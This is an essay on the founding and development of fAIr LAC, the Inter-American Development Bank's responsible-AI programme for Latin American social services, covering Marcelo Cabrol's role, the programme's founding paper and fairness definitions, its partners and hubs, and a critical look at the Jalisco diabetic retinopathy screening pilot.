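# Marcelo Cabrol and the founding of fAIr LAC, the Inter-American Development Bank's responsible AI initiative

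## How fAIr LAC began in the IDB's Social Sector

fAIr LAC is a programme that the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) started in 2019 to promote the responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social services in Latin America and the Caribbean. "LAC" is the usual abbreviation for the region, and the capitals in "fAIr" spell AI. The programme began in the bank's Social Sector, the department for education, health, social protection, labor markets, and gender and diversity. Marcelo Cabrol, an Argentine who had joined the bank in 1998, managed that department at the time.

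fAIr LAC calls AI responsible when the people in charge design, check and supervise it so that it respects rights and does not widen inequality. Many of the systems make predictions about people. In *Telefónica joins the fAIr LAC initiative*, an article for the Spanish telecommunications company that became one of the programme's partners, Dutra-Borges de Almeida mentions better medical diagnoses, forecasts of which pupils will drop out of school, and help with finding a job. A ministry that relies on a bad prediction may miss a sick patient or pass over a family that needed support, and those families often have no other provider.

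### A development bank and its departments

The IDB is a multilateral lender, meaning its member governments own it jointly. In a press release, the IDB (2023) says it was founded in 1959 and provides long-term financing for development in the region, along with research, policy advice, technical assistance and training.

The IDB is not a regulator, so it cannot forbid a hospital to use a diagnostic system or fine the company that sold it. It can pay for a trial of the system, publish a guide to checking it or send an adviser to the health ministry, but the ministry may then do as it likes. The bank has more control only over projects that it finances itself. According to the IDB, one of its divisions makes sure that every operation meets the bank's environmental and social standards. The entry *fAIr LAC* (2025) in the AI policy database of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries,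 accordingly lists the programme as "non-binding".

A development bank also approaches new technology differently from a regulator. The stated aim of the first fAIr LAC project was to support the "ethical and widespread use of AI" in social services. So the IDB wanted ministries to use more AI and to use it more carefully, and these aims can conflict when a careful review would lead a ministry to drop a system.

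The Social Sector is one of several departments that cover the policy fields in which the bank lends. Others on the IDB's list deal with infrastructure and energy, climate change, and productivity, trade and innovation. Together the departments employ more than 500 specialists in Washington and the 26 countries that borrow from the bank. fAIr LAC fitted into the Social Sector's wider programme of work on technology, which the IDB's *Social Digital* describes as using technology to offer more and better social services, in fields that include migration.

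The Social Sector works mainly with governments, but IDB Lab, the IDB Group's innovation laboratory, brought contacts with startups, investors, incubators and other private bodies. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence as a Starting Point and Not as an Aspiration* (Carrasco, Rosales and Turiso, 2023) describes fAIr LAC as having a public and a private side, divided in the same way. In 2020, IDB Lab staff began work on a questionnaire that young companies use to assess the ethics of their AI systems, and the staff have since used the method when deciding which projects to finance. This was about as close as the programme came to an enforceable rule, and it applied only to companies seeking IDB Lab funding.

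### Cabrol's career to 2019

Cabrol studied economics and political science at the Universidad del Salvador in Buenos Aires and public policy at Georgetown University in Washington, where he completed everything for a doctorate except the dissertation. He spent his first seven years at the bank as a specialist on social programmes in two regional departments. From 2005 to 2007 he advised the bank's executive vice-president. The OECD's *Marcelo Cabrol, Chief, Education Unit, Inter-American Development Bank*, a short biography from his next job, lists these early posts.

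Cabrol headed the Education Division from 2007 to 2012. According to *Marcelo Cabrol*, a biography on the website of Concordia, which hosts forums for public and private leaders, he promoted projects at the division that used new technology to widen access to schooling and improve its quality. He also set up partnerships with several Fortune 500 companies, non-profits and universities in more than 20 countries.

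According to the Global Entrepreneurship Network (GEN), Cabrol became manager of external relations in 2012, responsible for all of the bank's outside communications. He led the creation of Demand Solutions, which applied entrepreneurs' methods to problems in public health, transport, energy and citizen security. In a November 2014 article, collected on the IDB's *Marcelo Cabrol* page, he called for a culture of innovation that takes advantage of technology. The bank made him manager of the Social Sector in August 2017. Since the Education Division belongs to that department, he was returning to a department he knew, now also in charge of health, labor markets and its other areas.

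fAIr LAC looks a good deal like his earlier ventures: new technology in a social service, with large companies and universities as allies. The likeness makes it plausible that he had a hand in the programme's shape. It is thin evidence, though, because many international organisations were forming alliances with technology companies in these years, and because the biographies come from the bank or from hosts of its managers, and their tone is promotional. AS/COA's *Marcelo Cabrol*, from the Americas Society/Council of the Americas, a business and policy forum, introduces him as a "thought leader" who supports the ethical use of technology. That tells a reader what he wanted to be known for, which is worth something, but it does not connect him to any decision.

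### From technical cooperation to public launch

The earliest firm date for fAIr LAC is 24 April 2019. Early Warning System's *Fair LAC*, an entry in a public database of development bank projects, lists it as the project's "voting date", the day a bank's board considers a project for approval. The project, numbered RG-T3450, was a technical cooperation, which is a small IDB project that pays for advice, studies or training and is not a loan for public works or programmes. It cost $0.53 million. Its title begins "Fair LAC - Responsible Artificial Intelligence" and gives its purpose as efficient social services for everyone, fitted to the individual.

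The project was meant to help the bank build its own analytical and practical skills in this field, "starting with the Department of the Social Sector". It made sense for the bank's staff to learn first, since an education specialist who cannot tell a good dropout model from a bad one is not qualified to advise a minister about it. The project was also much more modest than the later talk of a regional alliance would suggest. Its budget, spread evenly over the 26 borrowing countries, would come to about $20,000 each.

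The database lists the project in risk category C, below categories A and B, which are for projects with the most serious environmental and social effects. The rating covers the project's own potential effects. Studies and training directly harm very few people, so the rating has little bearing on the risks of AI systems that governments might later adopt with the bank's encouragement.

The Early Warning System gives the total cost but no breakdown by activity, expected results or team leader's name. The bank's procurement notices show that it sought contractors for at least three pieces of work under RG-T3450. *Developing and testing an evaluation model for data-driven and AI products* concerned a method for judging AI systems. *Manual de IA responsable* was for a manual on preparing and carrying out public policy projects that use AI. *White paper on AI Regulation in Latin America and the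 Caribbean* was for advice to bodies with regulatory powers, which the bank itself lacks. All three are documents or methods, as would be expected from half a million dollars of advisory funding.

The IDB had another AI project before RG-T3450. Early Warning System's *Innovation in information management*, a database entry last updated by staff in January 2019, describes a technical cooperation meant to help countries carry out their digital strategies and adopt AI and other "disruptive technologies". So neither Cabrol nor his department introduced the bank to AI. fAIr LAC differed in its attention to ethics and its place in the bank's social sector.

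The public launch followed some months later. Carrasco and colleagues, writing for IDB Lab, date the programme to late 2019, and according to a flyer from UTEC, a technological university in Uruguay, the IDB Group launched it at the end of that year. Dutra-Borges de Almeida covers the launch from the partners' side but gives no date. She presents it as a joint act of the IDB, IDB Lab and several international partners, and mentions that the initiative took the form of a technical cooperation, which links the launch to the April project. The picture with her article shows Luis Alberto Moreno, then the bank's president, with representatives of the partners. She does not mention Cabrol.

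The bank issued the programme's founding paper, a 47-page technical note on its aims and methods, on 30 January 2020, nine months after the vote on the project. The catalogue record for *fAIr LAC* (Pombo, Cabrol and colleagues, 2020) lists RG-T3450 as the operation behind it, so the paper was a product of the project rather than the proposal for it. Outside experts had already given their views by then. The Spanish edition, *Adopción ética y responsable de la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (Cabrol, González and colleagues), opens with thanks to an advisory group of sixteen people.

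This sequence accounts for most of the disagreement over when fAIr LAC began. The start date is April 2019 if judged by the funding, or late 2019 if judged by the public event. The IDB's press release and *The IDB is bringing responsible and ethical AI to Latin America*, a post on the OECD's AI blog, give only the year 2019, which fits both. The OECD's policy database lists 2020 instead. A national contact point added that entry in July 2025 and probably took the year from the founding paper, though the entry gives no reason for it.

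The difference matters mainly for the question of who founded the programme, because people must have been working on the project before it reached a vote in April 2019. The launch and the paper show who backed fAIr LAC once it existed, but they are poor evidence of who thought of it.

### Cabrol's part and other people's

Cabrol's office fits well the role that large organisations call a sponsor, meaning the senior manager who gives a project a home, protects its staff time and answers for it to the people above. The programme's money came from others. fAIr LAC's *Who we are* lists Google, Microsoft and Telefónica as donors, who supplied funds, technical resources and contacts, and the bank's own technical cooperation paid for the early studies.

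Cabrol managed the Social Sector when the project went to a vote, and the project was to start in his department. He was also one of the founding paper's four authors. Anything beyond these recorded facts is inferred from his post. His consent seems close to certain, because the project could hardly have begun by training his own staff if he had opposed it. The public record of the founding does not establish whether he proposed the project, asked for the money, chose the name or brought in the companies.

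The evidence suggests that Cristina Pombo, an economist and principal advisor in the same department, led fAIr LAC day to day. A speaker's biography from a data conference, *Cristina Pombo Rivera*, says she advises the Social Sector's manager and division chiefs on digital strategy and in this capacity "spearheads" initiatives such as fAIr LAC. The IDB's author page, *Cristina Pombo*, also describes her as leading such initiatives and mentions fAIr LAC by name. Biographies tend to flatter their subjects, so these may overstate her role. But Cabrol's biographies from Concordia and AS/COA do not mention fAIr LAC at all, though Concordia's credits him with creating Demand Solutions. The Concordia text may be a little out of date, since much of it reads as if it was written soon after his appointment in 2017. Even so, if he had regarded fAIr LAC as his personal creation, at least one of the two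 would probably mention it.

The order of names on the founding paper is weak evidence of who did the work. The Spanish edition lists Cabrol, Natalia González, Pombo and Roberto Sánchez alphabetically by surname, so Cabrol's first place doesn't indicate that he did more than the others. The bank's catalogue puts Pombo first and keeps the other three in alphabetical order. This looks like a deliberate way to mark the lead author, though it could also be a cataloguer's arbitrary choice. Together with the biographies, it slightly strengthens the case for Pombo.

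People outside the Social Sector also helped design fAIr LAC. Gómez Mont, Del Pozo and colleagues (2020) write in *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good in Latin America and the Caribbean* that the IDB designed it in collaboration with C Minds, a Mexican organisation that works on technology policy, and with input from a group of regional experts. Constanza Gómez Mont, the report's first author, was one of the sixteen advisers thanked in the founding paper, so she was describing work she had taken part in. IDB Lab staff also worked on the programme. The UTEC flyer names César Rosales as fAIr LAC's coordinator at IDB Lab, alongside César Buenadicha, head of the lab's Discovery unit. Cabrol and his co-authors also thank Buenadicha for support and comments.

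## What the founding paper promised

Most of the founding paper, by Cabrol and colleagues, introduces AI and describes the harm it can do in social services. The rest sets out what fAIr LAC planned to do about it.

### Aims and uses

The programme aims to improve social services through responsible use of AI and, in time, to ease the region's growing inequality through those better services. Cabrol and colleagues put access to services ahead of efficiency, and the distribution of wealth ahead of its creation. They warn against a future in which poor people get mass-produced technology while only the rich get personal attention. A ministry short of doctors or caseworkers could quite easily let this happen, since software costs less than staff.

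The plan covers all of the Social Sector's fields. On health, the paper cites World Health Organization figures showing that medical errors harm about 138 million patients a year worldwide. Better health information systems would later let hospitals add algorithms that help prevent such errors. In education, software could adapt a course to each pupil's progress. In job placement, AI could match candidates with vacancies more efficiently and fairly, and give employers and training centers better information about the labor market.

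These examples fill less than a page and describe what AI might do, with no results from the region. Although the plan aims to reduce inequality, Cabrol and colleagues surprisingly offer no concrete use of AI in social protection, which includes cash support for poor families.

### Which systems the plan covers

Cabrol and colleagues took their definition of AI from the OECD. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment, in pursuit of goals people have set. The definition depends on what a system does, so a fairly simple statistical formula could count if it affects who gets a school place.

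Within social services, the plan covers any system that produces information for decisions, whether an official treats the output as advice or the system starts an action by itself. Including both was a good choice, because otherwise an agency could avoid scrutiny by pointing out that a human signs the final form.

Cabrol and colleagues focus mostly on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples instead of following rules written by programmers, as older "symbolic" systems do. The most common kind, supervised learning, uses past cases with known outcomes to adjust a model until it can predict the outcomes of new cases. An official may then have no written rule to inspect, and any prejudice in the past cases can pass into the model. They leave aside general AI, which most experts thought was many years away or impossible.

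The OECD changed its definition of an AI system in November 2023 to make clear that it includes systems that generate content. The founding paper predates that change and deals mostly with prediction and classification, so it is little help to a ministry that wants a chatbot to answer citizens' questions. But borrowing the OECD's definition helped the programme, because the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations now use the OECD's wording too.

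### Borrowed principles

The programme also borrowed its ethics. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which ministers adopted on 22 May 2019, contains five principles:

- AI should benefit people and the planet.
- It should respect the rule of law, human rights and fairness.
- People should be able to understand its results and challenge them.
- It should be robust, secure and safe.
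- Those who build and run it should be accountable for how it works.

An OECD recommendation is not legally binding, though the OECD expects governments that sign one to do their best to carry it out. Cabrol and colleagues list Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru as the region's six signatories. They seem to have missed Chile. According to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), all 36 OECD members signed, including Chile.

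By 2019 many organisations had published their own principles. Cabrol and colleagues chose to concentrate on the difficulties of applying the existing ones rather than write another set. I think this was the best decision in the paper, because the principles leave most of the practical work undone. Under the 2019 text, for instance, a person harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge the result using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. A ministry that takes this seriously needs someone to write the explanation, an office to receive the complaint and an official with the power to reverse the decision.

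 The OECD softened this passage in 2024, and its text now asks for the plain explanation only "where feasible and useful".

### Eight groups of challenges

Cabrol and colleagues listed eight groups of difficulties, based on workshops with specialists in the region, including members of the advisory group.

| Group | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Data and skills | Agencies keep records that do not fit together, poor rural areas barely appear in them, and too few people have technical training |
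| Policy design | A ministry adopts AI that it does not need, or pairs a working system with the wrong policy |
| Infrastructure and security | Personal data leak, or attackers fool a model with altered inputs |
| Problems in the data | Past discrimination shapes the examples, or some groups hardly feature in them |
| Technical development | Developers test a model on data it has already seen, or keep using it after conditions change |
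| Use in practice | A system makes systematic errors against one group, or burdens that group even without such errors |
| Accountability | The law does not settle who is liable, and nobody can explain a result |
| Effects on society | Officials ignore sound advice or bring back their own biases, jobs change, and a few organisations control the data |

Cabrol and colleagues list ordinary programming mistakes alongside unsettled legal questions and do not rank them. Their list has lasted reasonably well. Fundación Carolina (2024), a Spanish foundation, still cited it almost five years later.

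The most demanding item is whether a service needs AI at all. Cabrol and colleagues use the writer Evgeny Morozov's term "technological solutionism" for the belief that technology can solve social problems without suitable policies. They want an agency to weigh the risk to people's rights, the number of people affected and how vulnerable those people are. They also accept that AI will be of little use for some social problems. Even a necessary system that works technically can fail to help people if the policy around it is wrong. For example, an accurate list of pupils likely to drop out helps nobody if the school has no tutors or grants to offer them.

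This test can end with a decision to build nothing, yet the paper's English title includes "Responsible and Widespread Adoption", where the Spanish has "ethical and responsible". Cabrol and colleagues give no threshold at which a project should stop. They planned for the bank's social specialists and experts from the regional network to review pilot projects. The outside experts would have provided some check, but the department promoting the programme would have helped judge whether its own pilots were necessary.

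The paper's example of bias from past data is a recruitment system that Amazon tried out in 2015. Developers trained it on ten years of applications, marking each CV 1 if the company had accepted the candidate and 0 if not. Because men dominated the technology industry, the model consistently recommended a higher proportion of men. The marks recorded what recruiters had decided, not who would have done the job well. Welfare records could have the same defect if they show which families officials approved rather than which ones needed help.

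More data does not fix this problem, because more hiring records of the old kind would only have reinforced the old pattern in Amazon's model. It can help with a separate problem, when a group is too small in the training data. Cabrol and colleagues cite a 2018 study of commercial face-analysis services by Buolamwini and Gebru, which found error rates of 0.8% for white men and 34.7% for dark-skinned women. More photographs of dark-skinned women should narrow that gap.

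Deleting the column for gender is not enough either. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that a program can often predict the missing attribute from the other information. The founding paper also rejects this approach, known as "fairness through unawareness", but its reason is that the approach gives no way to evaluate the result.

On accountability, Cabrol and colleagues imagine an algorithm that sets the order in which an emergency department sees its patients, and ask who is responsible if one dies waiting. They ask the same about companies that rent out software as a service, and they call for money to compensate victims. They do not answer the question. The OECD principle does not settle it either, because it makes people accountable according to their roles without dividing the blame among hospital, doctor and supplier.

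The founding paper suggests that in high-risk situations AI should only support a human decision. That seems to leave the doctor responsible. But a doctor with a full waiting room may have no time to check the AI's ranking, which would make the human decision mostly a formality.

### Choosing a definition of fairness

A ministry that wants to check a system for bias has to decide what counts as a fair result. Cabrol and colleagues briefly define three options. Demographic parity requires that each group receive a benefit, such as school scholarships, at the same rate. Equality of opportunity requires that equally qualified people receive it at the same rate, whatever their group. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same result as a member of another group.

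In symbols, with A and B as the groups, the first two rules are:

- Demographic parity: P(award | A) = P(award | B)
- Equality of opportunity: P(award | A, qualified) = P(award | B, qualified)

An invented example shows how they conflict. A ministry has 200 scholarships and gives them only to qualified applicants. Group A has 600 applicants, of whom 240 are qualified, and group B has 400 applicants, of whom 80 are qualified.

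| Rule | Awards to A and B | Rate among all applicants | Rate among qualified applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 120 and 80 | 20% and 20% | 50% and 100% |
| Equality of opportunity | 150 and 50 | 25% and 12.5% | 62.5% and 62.5% |

The ministry cannot satisfy both demographic parity and equality of opportunity, because 40% of group A is qualified and only 20% of group B. Under demographic parity, every qualified applicant in group B gets a scholarship, but half the qualified applicants in group A do not. Under equality of opportunity, qualified applicants have the same chance in both groups, but group A applicants overall are twice as likely to get a scholarship.

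The conflict depends on every award going to a qualified applicant. If the ministry gave scholarships to 120 qualified people in group A, and to 40 qualified and 40 unqualified people in group B, it would satisfy both rules. Few ministries would want to defend that result, and Hardt and colleagues criticise demographic parity for allowing results like it.

Equality of opportunity also has a weakness, because it takes applicants' qualifications as given. If group B has fewer qualified applicants because its schools are worse, the rule passes that disadvantage on. Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017) raise this objection in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, a survey the founding paper cites. They doubt that the rule suits fields where discrimination has clearly limited people's prospects.

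Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues introduced in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), is not an easy solution because it relies on a model of cause and effect. To use it here, the ministry would have to estimate what grades an applicant from group B would have had as a member of group A, and people can reasonably disagree about that. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) cites formal proofs that other definitions of fairness also conflict as a sign that different policy settings need different definitions.

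Cabrol and colleagues similarly argue that the right definition can vary between countries and even between uses of one system, and that a society may decide to favour a group for a time to make up for past discrimination. They therefore leave the choice to be made in each context and promise to study it in the pilots. The mathematics supports this view, but they call only for "open discussions" and do not settle who should choose. A software supplier could end up choosing by default through its product's settings.

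### Three lines of action

The plan groups fAIr LAC's work under three headings, with local hubs to adapt it to each place.

**A diverse network.** The advisory group would guide the work, and fAIr LAC would look for partners already running similar projects. A public observatory would describe uses of AI in the region's social services, including projects with no link to the bank, to help others copy successful cases and good practices. Cabrol and colleagues do not mention failures, which would probably be at least as useful to a ministry deciding whether to buy a system.

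**Skills and pilots.** fAIr LAC would support experiments with advice, money and mentors, giving priority to projects that other places could copy. Officials and entrepreneurs would get training and practical guides. Those who used AI responsibly would earn recognition and access to finance.

To control quality and risk, fAIr LAC would provide guides on deciding whether a system is necessary, managing data and testing for fairness. It would also promote self-regulation by companies, technical standards and, eventually, official rules.

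A footnote leaves the detailed description of these activities to later documents. Some of those documents appeared, and an IDB summary (2022) lists ethical self-assessments and a guide to auditing algorithms.

### From self-regulation to law

The tools for controlling risk range from self-regulation, through standards, to law. Companies regulate themselves with internal guides and checklists, and fAIr LAC would offer an ethical self-assessment that any company could use. Independent bodies write standards, and an outside certifier can check a product against them. Laws carry clear penalties for breaking them. To inform later rules, the bank could help governments run supervised trials called regulatory sandboxes.

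Cabrol and colleagues adapted this scheme from *A Layered Model for AI Governance* (Gasser and Almeida, 2017), which places technical, ethical and legal layers between AI systems and society. It suggests working on standards and principles in the near term and later on legislation for mature uses. The founding paper relies more on companies, since it calls self-regulation a key initial step.

Its main argument is that industry moves faster than government. Companies at the frontier meet new problems first and can try out a checklist long before a parliament could pass a law. The United Nations University article *We keep debating AI law and AI governance separately* gives this some support, arguing that law usually arrives after the harm, while governance can influence a design earlier. It also warns that governance without legal authority often cannot be enforced.

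The main problem with self-regulation, as Cabrol and colleagues acknowledge, is that companies' incentives can conflict with the general welfare. They write that it therefore needs standards and official rules alongside it. How much this matters depends on the risk. A company has good reason to fix a fault that makes its product fail in front of a customer. It has much less reason to report that the product works badly for a small rural group, and almost none to tell a ministry that it does not need the product. Self-assessment is therefore weakest on the question of necessity, where the paper is most demanding. Market pressure will not help much either where families have no other provider.

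So self-regulation is defensible as a temporary measure, but the paper sets no date or condition for moving beyond it. The later record suggests that progress was slow. The IDB's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Growth in Latin America and the Caribbean*, a project to help companies adopt standards for responsible AI, was approved only in September 2024, with certification as part of the plan. In November 2025, the IDB's *fAIr Tech Radar* still described the region's regulatory frameworks as developing.

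### What the plan left out

The founding paper has no numerical targets, such as how many pilots fAIr LAC would run, how many officials it would train or how much any service should improve. It also has no budget, timetable or measure of inequality against which anyone could later judge the main aim. The paper is a non-binding technical note, and Cabrol and colleagues may have meant to settle these details elsewhere. But fAIr LAC's plan also has no reporting requirement like that of the OECD's principles, which are non-binding too but came with an instruction to report on their implementation after five years. That report led to the principles' 2024 revision.

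The plan also gives no one the power to enforce it. The bank could at least have made an independent review a condition of its own loans for AI projects. Cabrol and colleagues propose access to finance as a reward for good practice but do not require it. They also ask how people could contest an automated decision, but none of the planned activities would create a place to take complaints.

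## Who the partners were and what followed

fAIr LAC depended on other organisations to carry out its plan. Governments, universities, civil society groups and technology companies all joined, but they took on very different commitments.

### Partners by role

The table relies mostly on the lists that fAIr LAC publishes.

| Role | Main partners | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Google, Microsoft, Telefónica | Money, technical resources and contacts |
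| Advising | Sixteen individuals at first; later also Google, Microsoft, Telefónica, C Minds, Coding Rights and Northeastern University | Help with tools and good practice |
| Running a hub | Tecnológico de Monterrey, C Minds and the state government in Jalisco; AGESIC in Uruguay; CINDE in Costa Rica; C4IR in Colombia | Local alliances and projects |
| Public support | UNESCO, the development bank CAF, the Canadian research body CIFAR and others | They appear as "allies", with no specific task |

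fAIr LAC describes its allies as active participants who use their own resources, but it does not give details for each one. Some may have done little more than lend their names.

C Minds had the widest role. It helped design the programme, and Dutra-Borges de Almeida names it as the main partner at the launch. Its founder, Constanza Gómez Mont, was the first author of the 2020 report on AI for social good, one of the programme's first products. The report covered 12 countries and gathered examples of AI projects so that others in the region could learn from them. C Minds was therefore surveying a field it was also helping the bank promote, which gave it some reason to favour promising cases.

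Cabrol and colleagues thank the sixteen original advisers by name but do not give their employers. The group included people from outside business. Joana Varón founded Coding Rights, a Brazilian organisation that studies technology and human rights. Renata Ávila is a human rights lawyer, and Ricardo Baeza-Yates is a computer scientist. A later consultation record from the Government of Uruguay describes Javier Barreiro as a former technology director of AGESIC, the country's e-government agency, and Carolina Aguerre as a UNESCO consultant, though she may have had a different job in 2019.

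The advisers were supposed to comment on all of fAIr LAC's work and relate global debates to Latin American conditions. The founding paper gives them no power to stop a pilot. It thanks them, but that doesn't prove that each one agreed with the final plan.

### The hubs

A hub was a local alliance of public and private bodies that would run projects and share lessons with the rest of the region. Cabrol and colleagues count three hubs as of December 2019, in Jalisco, Uruguay and Costa Rica. But *Costa Rica will promote the responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2021), a notice from CINDE, Costa Rica's investment promotion agency, announces the launch of that country's hub on 29 September 2021. It calls the hub the fourth, after those in Mexico, Colombia and Uruguay.

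Neither document explains the difference. Most likely the bank had chosen Costa Rica by the end of 2019 but did not formally open the hub there until almost two years later, when Colombia already had one. If so, at least one hub counted in the founding paper was still only planned.

The hubs differed mainly in who ran them. In Uruguay, AGESIC used its hub to promote the government's AI strategy. According to fAIr LAC's *Uruguay*, the government opened the strategy to public consultation, answered the comments and adopted some of them. The Presidency supported the Colombian hub, which fAIr LAC's *Colombia* describes as helping public bodies apply the national ethical framework for AI. Both hubs had the advantage of working directly with the people who decide what governments buy.

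In Costa Rica, CINDE brought together an advisory council that, according to fAIr LAC's *Costa Rica*, meets every month. Its members include the education ministry, the social security fund, Microsoft and Intel. CINDE's notice lists the agency itself as the representative of civil society. CINDE is poorly placed to speak for a family that loses a benefit because of a faulty prediction, since its job is to attract foreign investors and its director welcomed the hub partly as a way to bring in technology companies.

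Jalisco has the best-documented hub. The bank, the state government, C Minds and the Guadalajara campus of Tecnológico de Monterrey, a private university, set it up. *Implementación de inteligencia artificial para mejorar la atención de la retinopatía diabética* (Tejerina, Pérez Cuevas and García Castro, 2023) reports that the hub's accelerator had supported more than 21 startups by 2023. The hub also had a laboratory for trying out AI on problems such as school dropout, violence against women and late diagnosis of disease.

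### Tools and guides

fAIr LAC's most visible products were documents. Besides the ethical self-assessment for companies and the guide to auditing algorithms, fAIr LAC offers an online course and a set of five tools "in a box" for applying ethical principles at every phase of a project. The bank and the OECD published a data science handbook for public policy in 2020. The bank's later AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence Framework for the Inter-American Development Bank Group* (Vargas, Muente Kunigami and colleagues, 2025), cites the handbook for its breakdown of the kinds of bias.

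fAIr LAC created a digital badge to give responsible companies the recognition that the founding paper had promised. fAIr LAC's *Entrepreneurship* explains that the badge recognises companies that have taken part in any of its activities, especially those that have completed the self-assessment. A company can earn the badge without any outside test of its AI system, though a customer could easily mistake it for a certificate that the company's product is safe.

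There is less evidence of the planned observatory of use cases. In 2025 the bank budgeted for a new platform on its own AI projects, where staff could look up lessons and problems. This suggests staff still had no easy way to find out what their colleagues had tried.

### The eye-screening pilot in Jalisco

Diabetes can cause diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can eventually blind a patient. Doctors can treat it if they find it early, but Tejerina and colleagues report that only 6% of diabetic patients in Mexico are referred to an eye specialist. Local clinics have no eye specialists, so the Jalisco hub tested whether AI could help the clinics find the patients who needed to see one.

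The pilot, RETINA-IA, ran in three public clinics in Guadalajara from August 2021 to March 2022. Optometrists photographed patients' retinas, and ophthalmologists graded the images remotely. EyeArt, a commercial AI system with US regulatory approval, also graded them, at about $9 per diagnosis. The AI gave only a preliminary result, which a specialist had to confirm.

The state government had already developed its own AI models for this task, but the clinics did not use them for preliminary diagnoses. According to a project entry at IRCAI, a research centre under UNESCO's auspices, the Global Partnership on AI selected the state's referral system as a responsible initiative in 2020. The pilot's first patient came a year later, so the selection is not evidence that the system worked in a clinic.

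RETINA-IA screened 1,053 people. The ophthalmologists' grades were:

| Finding | Patients |
|---|---|
| No apparent retinopathy | 633 |
| Mild or moderate retinopathy | 114 |
| Severe or proliferative retinopathy | 54 |
| Image impossible to grade | 187 |
| Missing eye | 65 |

Tejerina and colleagues highlight that about 29% of patients arrived without knowing that they had a retinal problem. This figure is misleading because it combines the last three rows of the table, and only the 54 patients with severe or proliferative disease, about 5% of the total, had retinopathy that called for a referral. Patients with unreadable images need another examination to find out whether they have a retinal problem.

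EyeArt correctly referred 286 of the 306 patients in those three rows, or 93%. Most of the 306 had an unreadable image or a missing eye, so this rate is also a poor measure of how well the system detects serious disease. Tejerina and colleagues do not report how many of the 20 patients it missed had severe or proliferative retinopathy. EyeArt also referred 190 of the 747 patients who did not need it, so about 40% of its referrals were unnecessary. In a state short of eye specialists, that could waste many appointments unless someone checks the referrals first, as the ophthalmologists did here.

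EyeArt was much worse at judging how far the disease had advanced. It correctly graded 6% of patients with mild retinopathy and 46% of those with the proliferative form, the most advanced. The case study's summary nevertheless describes EyeArt's performance at each level as good.

Patients' average wait for results fell from 14 days to one or two. The summary attributes this to AI, while the main text attributes it to cooperation with the ophthalmologists' association and the team's growing experience. AI may well have helped, but the pilot had no comparison group to separate these causes.

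The biggest loss of patients came after the screening, when only 129 of the 241 people the clinics referred to the public hospital went to their appointments. Some of the other 112 had moved, died or lost interest. This was the kind of policy failure the founding paper had warned about, since a better algorithm would not have brought the missing patients to the hospital.

Tejerina and colleagues also cite a forecast that extending the screening to seven clinics would bring benefits worth 9.5 times the extra cost over ten years. The forecast assumes that organised screening would reach 91% of a hypothetical group of 8,000 patients, compared with 36% under the existing system. It also assumes that each clinic would see eight people a day, though the pilot averaged five to seven. About 95% of the expected benefits are gains in productivity. The forecast treats the AI, the extra staff and the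 active search for patients as one package, and screening with human graders alone might have produced much of the same benefit.

The project had brought in fAIr LAC for its ethical approach, but its ethical preparation was surprisingly weak. The state health ministry's ethics committee approved the protocol. After work began, the team found that it had not fully settled who was legally responsible, who would keep the data or how far the patients' consent extended. The first consent form did not cover the use of patients' data in future studies. The team then appointed a committee of four experts in law, ethics, cybersecurity and governance, and restricted access to the main database on the experts' advice.

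I think publishing these mistakes was one of the most useful things the pilot did, because another health ministry can now settle the same questions before it sees a patient. There is less evidence that the screening itself spread. Vargas and colleagues write that AI projects in the region often fail to get past the pilot stage because users cannot integrate and maintain the systems.

### Evaluation and criticism

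The bank's Office of Evaluation and Oversight (OVE) does not appear to have evaluated fAIr LAC, although it would be the natural body to do so because it reports directly to the IDB's board and not to the managers who run the programmes. The most detailed evidence therefore comes from the bank's own publications, including the Jalisco case study. Readers can correct that study's headline figure using the data it contains, but the study can't replace an independent evaluation of the whole programme.

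There is also little criticism of fAIr LAC by name, although several objections to government AI apply to it. An article by APC, a network of internet rights groups, describes research by Coding Rights on six Latin American countries. It argues that governments adopt automated decisions as a "magic wand" for social problems, but that these systems do not remove bias. The founding paper gives a similar warning, and Coding Rights was one of fAIr LAC's experts.

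Another concern is company influence, since Google, Microsoft and Telefónica both helped fund and advised on ethical guidance that could affect their own businesses. Dutra-Borges de Almeida openly presents fAIr LAC as a place for Telefónica to "influence the definition of ethical standards of AI in Latin America". The programme had good reason to consult these companies, since they know how the technology works and where it fails. But it could have done so without making them donors, or at least published how much each one gave. Having critics such as Varón among the advisers reduces the concern but does not remove it.

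The guidance was also voluntary. Vargas and colleagues report that few companies in the region have adopted ethical approaches to AI, and that developers struggle to reconcile fairness and accountability with profit. Sceptics of self-regulation would have predicted this. But nine of the bank's 26 borrowing countries had no law protecting personal data in early 2025. In those countries a voluntary guide is better than nothing, though it gives people no right to compensation if a ministry misuses their data.

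People affected by AI systems had little formal say. Cabrol and colleagues describe the advisory group as a network of professionals and experts, with no places reserved for patients, pupils or people who receive benefits. Uruguay's public consultation is the best counterexample. The Jalisco team also surveyed people about its pilot and found that they considered the information clear, but a survey about a project gives people much less say than a vote on whether to run it.

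### From fAIr LAC to a bank-wide programme

In November 2023 the IDB and IDB Lab presented fAIr LAC+, a new phase of the programme. The Jamaica Observer's *IDB launches expanded platform for responsible AI in LAC* (2023) describes it as a "one-stop-shop" for consulting, training and tools. The new phase gave more attention to regulation, including helping governments draft rules and test them in supervised trials. The bank announced it at a meeting of the region's e-government leaders, which suggests that its audience now extended well beyond social services.

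In January 2025, the framework by Vargas and colleagues made fAIr LAC+ the mechanism for coordinating AI work across the IDB Group, which by then had more than 80 projects involving AI. The framework put more weight on productivity and economic growth than the founding paper had, and called for "rapid and responsible" adoption of AI.

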